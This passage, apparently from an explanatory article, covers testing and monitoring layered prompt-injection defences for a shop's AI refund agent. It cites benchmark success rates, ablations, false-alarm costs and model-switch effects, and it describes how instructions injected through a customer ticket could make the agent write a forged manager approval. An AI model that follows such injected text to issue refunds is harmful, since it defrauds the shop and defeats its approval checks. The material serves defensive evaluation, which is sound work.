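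The ban is equally deterministic but much less useful. It blocked every legitimate change, and it didn't stop attacks aimed at confidential details of the network's layout, because a different tool reads those details.

The approval check had no failures in 240 attack runs, largely because none of the attacks came with a real approval. The true failure rate for similar attacks could still be as high as 1.58%. Shayoni and colleagues also assume that attackers can't alter the approval record. If the shop let its agent write notes in that record, instructions injected through a ticket could get the agent to add the approval the attack needed.

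NetInjectBench doesn't test several layers together, and its attacks don't adapt. Its agents also choose only one action, so an injection can't build up over several steps. It still shows how to handle the claim in ticket 4127. The refund tool can check the shop's own records for a manager's approval, so the defence doesn't depend on the detector to identify whether the customer's claim is true.

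### Testing a stack

The shop could test its layers on a copy of the system with fake payments. It would give testers a clear goal, such as obtaining a £400 refund, describe every layer to them, and tell them the result of every attempt. Some testers should be people and others automated programs, since Nasr's team found that each still adds something. The shop should record the overall success rate and how many attempts the first success took.

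The test has to run long enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, one defence leaked 0.4% of the time over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds, and the worst leak became far more serious. The paper recommends at least 50 to 100 rounds. To support a claim that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, the shop would need about 3,000 attempts with no successes. Even then, the claim would cover only attacks like those tested.

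Testers should then switch off one layer at a time. If removing a detector changes nothing, it may be costing money and delaying customers for no benefit. A layer can even do harm. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) reports that several defences made an agent more likely to follow injections, apparently by distracting it. Testers need to devise new attacks for each reduced stack, because replaying attacks that failed against the full stack would make the remaining layers look stronger than they are.

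*AgentVisor* (2026) reports such a test of a defence that checks an agent's actions in several ways. Without the check that an action suits the task, direct injections succeeded 39.0% of the time. Without the check for the influence of untrusted data, indirect injections succeeded 13.3% of the time. Under indirect attack, the agent completed 66.7% of its legitimate tasks when the defence removed the injected part and let it continue, compared with 13.3% when the defence simply blocked suspicious requests.

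A test that counted only successful attacks would not have shown that difference. Each extra layer also adds false alarms. If three layers each wrongly stop 2% of honest tickets, independently of one another, together they stop 5.9%, or about 590 of the shop's 10,000 tickets a day. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test, adding up the layers' separate errors predicted that the stack would refuse 60% of a set of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. The shop's test set should include honest tickets that resemble attacks, such as requests to change a delivery address or tickets that accurately quote staff.

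A change of model can alter all these results. On several older agent benchmarks, at most 0.2% of attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 had succeeded, but 22.8% of the attacks saved from LLMail-Inject worked on it when the contest's defences were absent. The provider may also switch models without the customer noticing. Yang requested one version of a judge and got a different one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had answered. The shop should log that field and repeat its tests whenever the recorded model changes. Saved attacks are a good start, but testers also need to write new ones, because the new model may have different weaknesses.

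Once the system is running, the log should record each layer's verdict separately, including for calls that go ahead. An attacker who needs 1,000 attempts leaves hundreds of blocked ones in the log. If the shop sends a customer's tickets to an employee after ten blocks, an attacker whose attempts each have a 0.1% chance of success has about a 1% chance of succeeding before then. Someone with many accounts can get around this limit, so the shop should also look for similar wording across customers. AWS suggests that a rise in blocked requests may justify a different type of guardrail or another control.

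A successful attack appears in the log as an allowed call, so reviewing blocked calls won't reveal it. Each day, the shop could check a random 50 of its 1,000 refunds against courier reports and its own approval records. If one injected refund went through each day, and the employee recognised every one that was sampled, the shop would have about a 79% chance of finding at least one within 30 days.
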